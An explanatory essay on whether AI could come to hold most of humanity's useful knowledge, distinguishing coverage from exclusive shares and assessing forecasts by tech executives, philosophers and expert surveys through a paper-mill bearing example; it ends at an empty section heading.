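# Could advanced AI come to hold most of humanity's knowledge?

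## What it would mean for AI to hold most knowledge

Large language models are computer programs that learn from vast collections of text, images and code, and can then answer questions, write essays or work on problems. Many people now consult them where they once consulted a search engine, a handbook or a colleague. Some heads of AI companies and some philosophers expect these systems or their successors to hold or produce most of the world's useful knowledge within years. Useful knowledge means knowledge that helps someone explain, predict, make or decide something. It includes theorems and knowing how to start a particular old boiler, but mostly excludes facts like the number of tiles on a station floor.

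This definition doesn't specify who or what must do the knowing, and some would object to that. In a Swedish exchange in October 2026, the literature researcher Andreas Tranvik (2026) argued in *Kunskap är mänskligt!* ("Knowledge is human!") that knowledge is more than information, because individuals carry it, with their own bodies and voices and in particular social settings. If knowledge is defined this way, AI holds none, whatever it can do, and no evidence about machines could change that. The philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2026), in *Kunskapen kan förbli mänsklig, även i singulariteten* ("Knowledge can remain human, even in the singularity"), granted that knowledge as we know it depends on people who carry and share it, but replied that it should also explain the world and help people live in it. If human carriers were all that mattered, he argued, a shared belief in a flat earth would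 be just as good. That seems reason enough to define useful knowledge by its use. Tranvik's point then becomes a factual question about how much useful knowledge depends on bodies and settings that no machine can reach.

In a modest sense, an AI system holds knowledge if it can reliably supply it on request. This can be tested, though a philosopher may want more from a knower. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, supports this modest sense. It notes that scholars still dispute whether AI systems have justified beliefs, but sets that dispute aside. On its view, a system need not understand the truth to give justified answers, as long as it tracks the truth reliably.

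### One repair, four kinds of knowledge

Suppose a bearing is about to fail in the machine that dries the paper at a mill from the 1960s. The wet sheet runs over a long row of iron cylinders filled with steam, and each cylinder turns on bearings, which are steel rings with rollers between them.

The machine's manual gives the bearing's type number, the oil it needs and the order in which to take the housing apart. This is explicit knowledge, which someone has written down or could state in full. But the manual did not help the operator find the bad bearing among several dozen. She found it by ear, and if a new colleague asks her how, she may mention a rumble and then be unable to explain further. Know-how that people use but have not stated, and perhaps cannot state, is tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

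A mill needs a part that three suppliers list but only one has in stock, and that supplier's driver could deliver it on Thursday. A warehouse worker knows the part is in stock and the driver knows when he could deliver it, but by next week neither fact may be true. The economist Friedrich Hayek based an argument against central planning on this sort of dispersed knowledge, which consists of facts about particular times and places that are spread across many people, with no one holding them all.

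Understanding means grasping why something is so and how its parts depend on each other, beyond knowing that it is so. In this repair, steam passing through the cylinder's hollow shaft heats the bearing's inner ring more than the outer one. The inner ring expands and closes the small gap that the rollers need, and the bearing breaks up as it runs. A replacement with a wider gap prevents this. A mechanic can fit the right part from the type number alone, without knowing the reason. A mechanic who understands the reason can also work out what will happen when the mill raises its steam pressure next year, and can see that an unheated roll elsewhere in the building does not need the same part.

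### Four claims in one sentence

The weakest form of the prediction that AI will hold most knowledge is that AI will be able to supply most of it on demand. The measure for this is a party's coverage share, the proportion of all useful knowledge that it can reliably supply, whether or not others can too. AI's coverage share can grow without reducing people's. If a model can give a bearing's type number, for example, people can still look it up in the manual. The coverage shares of AI and of people can therefore add up to far more than 100 per cent.

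The claim that AI alone can supply most knowledge is much stronger than the claim that AI can supply it. A party's exclusive share is the part of all useful knowledge that only that party can supply. If the mill burned its papers and the machine's builder went bankrupt, the contents of the manual might survive only in a model that had trained on a scan of it. The type number would then be part of AI's exclusive share, but only until someone printed it out. A system could therefore cover nearly everything people know and still hold almost nothing exclusively.

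Other forecasts concern where knowledge comes from. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that AI could soon "become the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. This can come true while AI's exclusive share stays at zero, provided that people learn each result as it appears. A model can also cover a great deal of existing knowledge without having discovered any of it.

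The claim that draws the most attention is about intellectual capacity rather than any of these. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that "more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside inside of data centres than outside" by the end of 2028, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Only a couple of years away from true superintelligence*. He tied this to early versions of superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. His words concern how much thinking can go on in a place, not how much anyone there knows. Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028* changed "outside" to "residing in human minds", which narrows the comparison to machines against people. Readers could easily go on to conclude that AI will know more than we do, which Altman did not claim in that sentence.

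Thinking power is probably a poor measure of knowledge. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from techne, a more general ability to solve problems, for instance with tools. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably. If capacity determined how much people know, a medieval town would have known about as much as a modern one of the same size. Capacity can also grow without much visible result. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, an essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, lists recent feats of AI in mathematics, including a disproof of the long-open Jacobian conjecture, but observes that people still drive to work, sit at a computer and collect a paycheck much as before. The effects may simply lag, and the essay mentions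 bottlenecks such as governance as one explanation. It is therefore weak evidence about the long run, but it does show that thinking power and useful knowledge have to be measured separately.

### How a language model stores a fact

A language model consists mainly of parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have many billions of them, and before training their values are close to random. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose the text is "bearings on steam-heated cylinders need extra" and the next word is "clearance", the engineer's term for a gap between parts. The untrained model gives "clearance" a tiny probability. The training program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have raised that probability, then shifts each one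 slightly in that direction. It repeats this process across trillions of tokens.

After training on enough differently worded passages about hot bearings, the model's parameters make "clearance" likely wherever it fits. The model stores the fact only as this tendency, which is spread across many parameters that each contribute to many other facts, so nobody can open the model and find a line that states it. When a user asks about the mill's bearing, the model turns each token of the question into a list of numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers. In each layer, the parameters combine information from different tokens, so that the numbers for "cylinder" come to reflect "steam", and add information that training has linked to the combination. The model then produces a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. Later training,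 on sample answers and on scores for the model's own attempts, changes how it responds and adds some skill.

Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can answer from its trained parameters, without looking anything up. A model learns a fact well if it appears in thousands of training documents, but may not learn one that appears in a single manual. Because the model produces a next token either way, it can fill a gap in its knowledge with a fluent false answer, or "hallucination". Marchal and colleagues describe hallucinations as a persistent issue despite progress. The parameters also stay fixed once training stops. Marchal and colleagues ask whether a system that learns that Leo XIV is the new pope can also update what depends on that fact, such as its answers about the Catholic Church's views on certain issues.

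Retrieval gets around some of this. While answering, the system turns the question into a search, fetches a few pages of documents or data, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model's output then depends on both its parameters and the fetched text. The parameters do not change, so without those pages the model can answer only what it could before.

It is debatable whether an AI system holds knowledge that it can only look up. A mill manager who needs an answer at two in the morning gets the same one whether it comes from the model's parameters or a scanned manual. People also rely on the testimony of others, because, as Marchal and colleagues note, no one has the time or ability to master every subject. Nobody thinks less of an engineer who checks a table. One argument against counting such knowledge as the system's own is that people wrote the manual, and anyone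 else with access could already read it.

Retrieved knowledge should therefore count towards AI's coverage share, but not towards its exclusive share as long as people can still reach and use the source. Credit for producing the knowledge stays with whoever wrote it. Retrieval doesn't provide coverage where the system has no access, and current models have limited ability to get information from proprietary or specialised interfaces. It also doesn't provide coverage where someone has planted false data in the collection the system searches.

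Looking things up also takes knowledge. Dagens PS's *KTH-professor* reports that Gabriel Skantze, a professor at KTH in Stockholm who has studied conversational AI for 25 years, believes people who outsource all their knowledge will be unable to ask the right questions. He was talking about people, but a model with nothing in its parameters about heat and bearing gaps would also be unlikely to search for them, so retrieval extends parametric knowledge but cannot fully replace it.

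### The argument and its premises

The argument that AI will hold most useful knowledge, so much that the share people hold hardly matters, rests on four premises. Few of its supporters state all four.

1. Most useful knowledge is on record or could be.
2. AI can absorb that record and recall it reliably.
3. AI will add new knowledge faster than people learn it.
4. What stays with people alone is small or unimportant.

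The premise about records depends heavily on the words "could be". A microphone on each bearing housing, together with a log of which bearings later failed, might teach a program the sound that the operator listens for without her having to describe it. So tacit knowledge may be recordable even if nobody can state it. But someone has to fit the microphones, and enough bearings have to fail for the program to learn from them. Marchal and colleagues imagine a surgeon or a craftsman demonstrating a movement for a robot to copy and refine, and AI agents that help to write down oral traditions. These are prospects, and the knowledge stays unrecorded until someone carries them out. Dispersed knowledge is hard to record because it can change quickly, as when the warehouse's stock changes before anyone has entered it.

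Tranvik and Stenseke disagree about whether AI can recall knowledge reliably. Tranvik regards hallucination as a built-in indifference to truth that greater ability does not remove. Stenseke answers that some error is unavoidable for any finite knower, including people, and that developers can train models to check their own claims and admit when they are unsure. He is right that making some errors does not disqualify a knower, but the errors may still be too frequent for a mill to rely on the model. Only measurement in each field can settle that.

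The first two premises support only the coverage claim. To reach exclusive knowledge, the argument also needs the third, that AI discovers more than people manage to learn. Discovering more than people discover is not enough, because each result that people learn leaves the exclusive share. Thinking capacity enters the argument here, as one reason to expect fast discovery. Stenseke (2026), in *Välkommen till singulariteten!* ("Welcome to the singularity!"), sketches how philosophy might reach this point. After a transition period, in which people test whether AI philosophises better than they do, comes an age of verification, in which human philosophers mostly read and check what AI has written. Last comes an age of monks, in which progress outruns human comprehension and people, with nothing new to add, spend their time trying to understand. Stenseke calls the scheme simplified and speculative.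 It also starts from a narrower claim than it ends with. He expects AI to surpass most people soon, if it has not already, at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge, but much useful knowledge, including the operator's, does not come in the form of such tasks.

The phrase "small or unimportant" in the last premise combines two very different conditions. The operator's ability to hear a bad bearing is a tiny part of what it takes to run a paper mill, but if nothing else can find the fault, the mill can't run without it. Economists call this kind of step a weak link, because it limits the output of the whole process however good the other steps are. A party could therefore supply 99 per cent of the knowledge for a job and still not get it done. Stenseke's own sketch includes what may be an important remainder. He writes that human checking matters especially in ethics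 and political philosophy, because theories there must ultimately be tested against human practice and preference. The mathematician I. J. Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make demands even more of this premise, since a single weak link that only people can fix would be enough to make the claim false.

People discuss this as a risk as well as a forecast, because they need knowledge of their own to check a system that knows more and to manage when it fails. A mill manager who doesn't understand bearings can't judge an AI's recommendation about them, and once the last mechanic has retired, rejecting it means leaving the machine idle. Marchal and colleagues describe a possible future in which people depend completely on AI agents for expertise in fields that people can largely no longer understand. Some of the people building these systems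 share the worry. Wang predicted that AI would become the greatest contributor to progress, but warned in the same post that humanity may lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint. According to Webindia123's *I love people more* (2026), Altman has since proposed evolving limits on how much smarter than people such systems may become, with further advances depending on stronger safety measures.

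## Forecasts from company heads, philosophers and expert surveys

Between December 2025 and November 2026, three technology executives, a philosopher and the writer of an unreviewed manuscript made predictions relevant to how much knowledge AI will hold or produce. Their predictions concern quite different quantities.

| Forecaster | Date | Deadline | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | December 2025 | December 2027 to December 2028 | Share of the world's knowledge that AI generates |
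| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2026 | End of 2028 | Intellectual capacity inside and outside data centres |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and Tesla | July 2026 | About mid-2031 | AI against the sum of human intelligence |
| Jakob Stenseke, philosopher | October 2026 | None | Who does original philosophy |
| Jad Nohra, manuscript writer | November 2026 | About 2030 | How much science a single AI can know |

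Huang, Altman and Musk all run companies that gain if customers and investors expect AI to become very powerful. Stenseke agrees that people should be wary of visions of the future from anyone who stands to gain money or power by spreading them. But he adds that a claim isn't false because of who makes it, and that the climate crisis would be just as real if Hitler had warned of it. A speaker's interest is still a good reason to check the evidence, and these three offered little.

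### Huang: 90 per cent of the world's knowledge

Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. He predicted on Joe Rogan's podcast that in two or three years "90% of the world's knowledge will likely be generated by AI". Rogan had raised the fear that people would lose control of AI and stop being the dominant species. Huang called that outcome extremely unlikely, though he believed that a machine could imitate human intelligence, break problems down and solve them. Zuhair quotes the exchange in *"An AI Doomsday Is Never Going to Happen", Says NVIDIA's Jensen Huang*. Huang gave no calculation or evidence for the 90% figure in that exchange, which was mainly about whether AI is dangerous.

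Huang's sentence is about producing knowledge rather than holding it, but it is unclear whether he meant all the knowledge in the world or only the new knowledge produced in a given year. Suppose people have built up 100 units of knowledge and add 4 more each year (the numbers are invented), so that they have 112 after three years. On the first reading, AI would need to have generated nine times as much by then, or 1,008 units. That is an average of 336 units a year, 84 times the human rate, starting immediately. On the second reading, AI would need to reach 36 units a year by the deadline, which is nine times the human rate.

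Huang may also have meant text. If a model explains the same bearing's clearance to a million mechanics, it generates a million passages that add nothing to the manual. The forecast could then come true without any discoveries, so a fair test has to exclude repetition. One could ask specialists in several fields to list the most important new results of 2028 and say where each came from. If people still supplied the main idea for most of the results in medicine, engineering and history, Huang would be wrong about the world's new knowledge, even if AI had taken over mathematics. The specialists would also have to agree on whom to credit when a person chose the problem and a model solved it.

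Huang's figure doesn't support Zuhair's conclusion that artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people across intellectual work, is unavoidable. A much weaker system could write nine tenths of the world's text, because writing a lot of text mostly takes a lot of computing. More computing would be good for Nvidia whether Huang had in mind general intelligence or only a large volume of text.

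### Altman and Musk: more intelligence than everyone together

Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026, "I think AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years" (quoted in Nairametrics, 2026). Altman had earlier made a similar prediction, that data centres could contain more intellectual capacity than the rest of the world by the end of 2028. If nearly all the capacity outside data centres belongs to people, both men are predicting that AI could overtake humanity as a whole, with Altman's date about two and a half years earlier.

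Neither man explained how to add up intelligence. One method would be to convert AI's output into hours of human work and compare the total with the hours that people spend on intellectual work. If a model drafts a report that would take an analyst six hours, a million such reports a day would count as six million hours. By this measure, AI could surpass people through volume alone, even if it couldn't do the hardest things they do.

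The volume of thinking is also a poor guide to knowledge. A million copies of one model can do a million times as much thinking as a single copy, but they all start with the same parameters and so the same parametric knowledge. Knowledge varies much more between people. Jephte Ioudom, who founded a data analytics and software consultancy, told Nairametrics that Musk's claim was "an overstretch", since the human brain is complex and no two are the same. Complexity is a weak objection, because a machine may outdo a brain without working like one. The variety of brains matters more, at least for dispersed knowledge, such as what the warehouse worker knows about the part and what the driver knows about Thursday. More copies of a model will not know these things unless someone tells them.

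Both forecasts are based on the present pace of progress. Forbes India reports that Altman's depends on progress continuing on its current trajectory. Musk spoke of an unstoppable momentum and said there are sometimes several announcements of AI breakthroughs in a day. The number of announcements is poor evidence, since companies decide what to call a breakthrough. The pace itself is better evidence, but someone who extrapolates from it still has to say what is growing and how far it has to go, which neither man did in these remarks.

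Some of their other statements would be easier to check. In the same speech, Altman said a superintelligent system could run a major corporation better than human executives and do better original research than leading scientists, and he thought this could happen soon. Companies might keep human executives for legal reasons long after AI could do the job, so research is the better test. If leading scientists still choose and solve research problems better than any AI at the end of 2028, early superintelligence will not have arrived when he thought it might.

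Musk went further and said there wouldn't really be anything that AI couldn't do better than people, except perhaps being human. One ordinary job would refute this, for example if the operator at the paper mill can still find a failing bearing by ear in 2031 and no machine can do it as well. His exception could make the forecast harder to refute, though, because a defender might argue that comforting a patient or judging a poem is part of being human. Both forecasts also rely on "could" and "may", and neither man gave a probability, so strictly speaking no outcome would prove either of them wrong.

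Their interests are mixed. OpenAI sells access to AI models, but Altman used the speech to call for an international body like the atomic energy agency, and he warned that centralising AI in one company or country could lead to ruin. Such warnings don't obviously help sales, although they do make the product seem momentous. Musk proposed that the leading companies hold a call about safety every week or two, and that competitors get one or two weeks of early access to each other's models. That might well catch dangerous flaws, but it would also give his own AI company an early look at its rivals' work. He told *The Economist* that he couldn't stop the progress of AI and robots even if he wanted to, a belief that suits his business interests because he builds both.

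### Stenseke and Vervoort: the future of philosophy

Stenseke has less to gain, because he is a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and human philosophy becomes a pastime in his scenario. His forecast covers only philosophy, and he gives no dates or figure for how much knowledge AI would hold.

Stenseke writes that for years academics and others have said AI can do one thing but never another, and then AI has done it. His examples are AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go a decade ago; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; ChatGPT; gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad; and the mathematical results that OpenAI published in autumn 2026. Given this record, he thinks it wiser now to assume that AI will soon do whatever it cannot yet do.

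AI's record is impressive, and anyone who bet against it at each step would have lost. But most of the achievements on the list have a clear test of success, which philosophy lacks. A game of Go has a winner, laboratories can measure a protein's shape, and examiners can mark a proof. Developers can train a system towards such a goal, and everyone can see when it gets there. Philosophers often disagree about whether an argument succeeds, and some of the most admired philosophy changed the questions instead of answering them. Stenseke considers this difficulty when he asks whether an AI could produce a metaphysical system in the class of Kant's. He allows that such creativity may require having a world of one's own to doubt, though he wouldn't dare to put too much hope in that possibility.

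If nothing like this holds AI back, he expects philosophy to pass through a transition period, a verification age and a monk age. In the transition period, philosophers build benchmarks and hold competitions to compare AI with themselves. In the verification age, philosophers with good judgement choose problems for AI and check its work, though in logic and decision theory machines can probably do the checking. Some people still write philosophy without AI, but readers suspect that a machine was involved. Late in this age, philosophers become something like priests, interpreting work they only partly understand and passing it on to others, until AI gets better at that too.

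Stenseke predicts that by the monk age, human researchers will no longer be able to keep up with the machines. They will give up basic research and try to understand the fragments of knowledge that the machines leave behind, with a superintelligent tutor always available. He doesn't find this entirely gloomy, since many philosophers already spend their careers trying to understand Kant. The whole forecast is conditional on humanity surviving the development of AI.

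Stenseke doesn't estimate the share of philosophy that only AI would know, but his stages imply how it would change. The share stays small while people can check and understand what AI discovers, because they then learn it too. In the monk age, it would grow with every result that people fail to grasp. Tranvik accused Stenseke of technological determinism for writing about "when" AI surpasses philosophers and not "if". In his reply, Stenseke describes the monk age as a time when more people than before share, understand and discuss knowledge. That is compatible with a growing AI share only if people's understanding grows but AI's results grow faster, so that people know more philosophy than they do today but a smaller share of the total.

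Stenseke's forecast is hard to refute because it gives no dates. If human philosophers won every competition for 20 years, he could still say that the transition was taking longer than expected. Human judges may also mark down work that is too advanced for them to understand.

The philosopher Louis Vervoort has made the narrower prediction that language models will take over more and more of the work of building philosophical theories. Laas described his view on Estonian radio in *filosoofia automatiseerimisest* ("on the automation of philosophy"). Vervoort thinks that philosophy should solve problems, and he prefers smaller ones, such as what causation is, to the meaning of life. The first step is to map the solutions that others have proposed, which he believes language models already do very well. The second is to find a consistent theory that solves as many connected problems as possible.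 An account of causation, for instance, should fit both science and the intuition that people are responsible for what they freely choose.

One could test this by giving the same cluster of problems to models and philosophers each year, and asking judges who don't know who wrote each answer to look for contradictions and gaps. Laas objects that solving problems is only part of philosophy. Socrates unsettled what people thought they knew, and Hegel offered a new way of seeing the world. Laas thinks models may manage both within the limits of their training data, but leaves open whether they could go beyond it and found a new school. Vervoort could therefore be right about the theories even if Stenseke is wrong about the monks.

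### Nohra: one machine that knows all of science

Nobody can read all of science any more. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 300 days a year, gets through 1.8 billion words in 50 years, which is about 300,000 articles of 6,000 words each. Journals publish well over a million articles every year.

Downes (2026), in *Measuring Science in Bits, Watts and Lifetimes*, summarises Jad Nohra's manuscript on the limits of what one person or a team can know. Nohra argues that one person could know all of science until about 1750. After that, people had to divide science into disciplines and specialisms, and the limit on what each of them could know gradually slowed progress. He claims that one AI can already "know" all of mathematics and that by about 2030 one will be able to know all of science, so it would not need specialisms. He calls this AI the Universal Genius Machine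 and writes that the last missing piece, reasoning, is on its way.

The units in the title, which are bits for information, watts for power and lifetimes for human time, suggest how such a comparison works. A researcher would estimate how much information science contains and how much of it a person can store or take in over a lifetime, then find when the first amount exceeded the second. The same comparison for machines would show when a machine could match the amount of information in science.

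Nohra has a point about the drawbacks of specialisation. *Mathematical knowledge management is needed*, a paper about keeping track of mathematical results, describes how researchers did a lot of work on a question about commuting differential operators before discovering that Burchnall and Chaundy had published the answer in 1928. A system that had absorbed the whole literature might have spared them that work.

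The date of 1750 is much less certain, at least if it depends on how much a brain can store. The same paper gives estimates of human memory that range from a billion bits (10⁹) to a hundred billion billion (10²⁰). The largest is 10¹¹ times the smallest, or between 36 and 37 doublings. If recorded science doubles every 15 years, the choice of estimate could move the date at which it outgrew one person's memory by almost 550 years. Even the narrower range that comes from counting synapses, the connections between brain cells, could move the date by a century.

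The paper also quotes Robert Burton, an English scholar who, more than a century before 1750, wrote with delight of thousands of authors, whose names alone could fill volumes. Burton meant all kinds of books, and Nohra could reply that science was a small part of them. But this shows how much Nohra's date depends on what he counts as science. A learned person in 1750 might have read the main works of physics and astronomy and still not have known how to build a ship or smelt iron.

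The forecast for 2030 depends just as much on what "know" means. Even a model that has trained on every paper may not have learned a result that appears in only one. Nohra's remark about reasoning raises another doubt, because someone who could recite every theorem but couldn't reason from them would hardly know mathematics. Scientific papers also leave out much of what it takes to make an experiment work. Examiners could test the forecast in 2030 by drawing papers at random from every science, writing questions about what follows from each result, and comparing a single AI system's answers with those of specialists in each field. If the system did clearly worse in even a few sciences, Nohra's date would be wrong. Downes mentions no employer or product that would give Nohra a stake in the answer.

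### What surveys of experts have asked

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the organisers write down a definition and ask many people for a probability or a date. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, ran the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports their combined forecast of a 10 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

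When AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation, they gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. When the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the date was 2047, 69 years earlier. This gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. These researchers know how AI works, but they don't seem to have had stable views about when it will reach such a general goal.

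*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026 from its regular panel of experts and from superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so these dates may well be too late.

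Musk's claim is the easiest to compare with the surveys, since he too spoke of everything that people can do. His deadline of 2031 is much closer to the researchers' 10 per cent date than to their 50 per cent date, so in 2023 they would have thought him probably wrong. The other forecasts are harder to compare, because the survey questions are about *every* task or occupation, while the claim about knowledge is only about *most* of it. Suppose AI overtakes professionals in 990 out of 1,000 occupations by 2030 and in the last ten by 2050. The correct answer to the institute's question would be 2050, even though AI would have covered most professional knowledge for 20 years. Someone could therefore accept the panel's date and also agree with Nohra about 2030.

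Some forecasters expect change much sooner than the panel does. The AI Futures Project, a small group that specialises in predicting AI progress, now estimates that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027, according to jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. The group changed its estimate in response to recent progress in automating AI research, which is stronger evidence than Musk's count of announcements. But the estimate is about how fast AI improves, and better AI would probably speed up discovery in mathematics before medicine, where researchers still have to wait to see whether patients recover.

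None of these questions is about knowledge, and no large survey of AI experts seems to have included a question about what share of it AI will hold or produce. A usable question would be about something people can count. For example, if 1,000 questions were drawn at random from those that people needed to answer at work last week, how many would the best AI system in 2030 answer correctly? The sample would have to include the operator's question about which bearing is failing as well as questions answered in the manual. Experts might predict 600 or 990, and either forecast could be checked against the result.

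## How AI's share of knowledge could be calculated

Counting the work questions that AI answers correctly would measure its coverage share. But people might be able to answer most of the same questions, so the count would not show whether AI knows anything they don't.

A useful calculation of AI's share of knowledge has to track what both AI and humans hold, because AI can learn something without taking it from anyone. *The Knowledge Concentration* (Downes, 2026) rejects the idea that learning is the same as stealing knowledge. Land is easier to divide, because if a farmer owns 60 hectares of a 100-hectare valley, everyone else can own at most 40.

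### Two formulas and a worked example

Let A be the set of items that AI can reliably supply, and H the set that people can supply without AI. The union A∪H contains every item that at least one side can supply, and A\H contains the items that AI can supply and people cannot. Each item has a weight for its usefulness, and w(A) is the total weight of the items in A. Then:

- AI's coverage share is w(A)/w(A∪H).
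- AI's exclusive share is w(A\H)/w(A∪H).

Swapping A and H gives the shares for people.

Suppose there are 100 items of equal weight. AI and people both hold 60 of them, only people hold 25, and only AI holds 15. AI then holds 75 per cent of the items and people hold 85 per cent. The table shows how these percentages change with different weights or items.

| Case | AI covers | People cover | Only AI | Only people |
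|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, equal weights | 75% | 85% | 15% | 25% |
| The 25 people-only items count three times | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Equal weights, plus 200 items that only AI has | 92% | 28% | 72% | 8% |
| The 200 added items count a tenth each | 79% | 71% | 29% | 21% |

If the items only people know count three times, they weigh 75 and the total rises to 150. AI's 75 items then make up half of the total, although AI knows as much as before. If all items count equally and AI gains 200 new ones, people still know everything they knew before, and their coverage falls to 28 per cent only because the total triples to 300. If each new item counts for a tenth as much, perhaps because most are minor results in one field, people's coverage rises back to 71 per cent.

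AI's exclusive share and people's coverage share add up to 100 per cent, because any item that people can't supply is one that only AI can. If AI alone comes to hold most useful knowledge, people will therefore cover less than half of it. With the 200 extra items, AI's exclusive share passes half once each of them is worth more than 0.35 of an ordinary item. Even a large number of discoveries isn't enough to show that AI alone holds most useful knowledge, because someone also has to judge what a typical one is worth.

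The total includes only what people or AI can supply, so neither share shows how much remains to be discovered. If people forgot 20 of the 60 shared items, AI's exclusive share would rise from 15 to 35 per cent without AI learning anything.

People can also learn what only AI knew. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) divides knowledge in the same way, into what both people and machines know, what only people know and what only machines know. The researchers looked for machine-only knowledge in AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal numbers for patterns that represented ideas behind its plans. They kept the ideas that contained something absent from human games and that another AI could learn, then turned them into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would capture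 with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

Four top grandmasters tried such puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then found more of its moves in new positions. They learned from examples, so nobody had to put the ideas into words. If people learned five of AI's 15 exclusive items this way, their coverage would rise to 90 per cent and AI's exclusive share would fall to 10 per cent, while AI would still cover 75 per cent. However, the researchers had picked teachable ideas and pupils who were among the world's best players, so although the experiment shows that some machine-only knowledge can become shared, it doesn't show how much.

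### Bits, facts, questions or tasks

The example depends on dividing knowledge into items, and someone has to decide what counts as an item. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, call the choice of unit the key methodological decision and argue that it depends on the research question. They measured information in bits, as the mathematician Claude Shannon defined them in 1948. One bit is the amount of information that halves the receiver's uncertainty. If any one of a mill's 64 bearings could be the bad one, identifying it takes six bits, because halving 64 six times leaves one.

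Engineers use bits to measure how much data a cable can carry, but a count of bits doesn't measure how useful the data is. Shannon estimated that English text contains about one bit per character, so a 300-page manual with 2,000 characters per page holds about 75 kilobytes. A few seconds of video can take up more than that. A page of random letters also contains more bits than a page of the manual, because a reader can't guess any letter from the ones before it.

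Facts seem closer to what people mean by knowledge, but they are hard to count. Someone who knows that a gap is wider than 0.1 millimetres also knows that it is wider than 0.09 millimetres, 0.08 millimetres and infinitely many other widths. A researcher therefore needs a rule for which facts to count and which to merge. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) devised such rules for mathematical theorems and human diseases in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked language models for 20 theorems at a time, up to 30,000 times, and looked up the names on Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites. They counted two names as one theorem if both led to the same page.

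Their totals depended heavily on which names they counted. When they accepted only names that included the word "theorem", they estimated that the larger of two LLaMA models knew 1,706 and the smaller 1,331, a lead of 28 per cent. When they also accepted laws, formulas, conjectures and the like, the estimates were 2,645 and 2,640, and the lead almost disappeared.

A more serious drawback for measuring the exclusive share is that this method counts only what people have already recorded, so it can never find an exclusive item. If a model had discovered a theorem that no person knew, the theorem's name would not appear on any reference site, and the researchers would have thrown it out as a hallucination. Schut and colleagues had an easier task because they studied chess, where strong play is good evidence for an idea even if no book contains it.

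An advantage of using questions is that they can measure partial knowledge. If the operator can narrow 64 bearings down to two by ear, she has ruled out 62 of the 63 wrong answers. But the result depends on who chooses the questions. An examiner who writes them from textbooks will mostly test explicit knowledge, and one who asks for the type number of every bearing in the mill can turn a single page of the manual into 64 questions.

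Counting tasks can capture tacit knowledge, because a machine can be tested on whether it finds a bad bearing even if nobody can explain how to find one. Stenseke's forecast is about tasks, but only those defined well enough to judge. Tasks also require more than knowledge. A model might give exact instructions for changing a bearing but fail the task because it can't hold a spanner. Questions that people actually needed to answer at work are probably still the fairest basis, with tasks added for know-how that nobody can put into an answer.

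### What each item is worth

Treanor, a philosopher who studies how to measure knowledge, observes that people can know more or less, both overall and about particular subjects. If you know more about some topics and I know more about others, we have to decide how much each topic counts to say which of us knows more overall. The same is true when comparing AI with people.

An analyst could weight each item of knowledge by how often people need it or by what they lose without it. Suppose the mill's staff need type numbers 50 times a year and would lose ten minutes each time they didn't have one. They need someone to hear a failing bearing only twice a year, but each failure that nobody hears stops the machine for a day. The type numbers count 25 times as much as the operator's ability to hear a failing bearing if the analyst weights by frequency, but her ability counts nearly six times as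 much as the type numbers if the weight is hours lost (48 hours a year against a little over eight). AI's share of the mill's knowledge could therefore look large or small depending on the weight, and both weights are reasonable.

Market prices aren't neutral weights, because they reflect scarcity as well as usefulness. Once any phone can supply a type number, nobody will pay much for it, even though the mill needs it as much as ever. AI's coverage share could therefore fall as AI improved, because the items it supplied would become cheap while the operator's skill stayed expensive.

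Even with good weights, the formulas assume that the values of separate items can be added together. This assumption fails when one missing item prevents the whole job from being done, so a separate test is needed to check whether the work gets done.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

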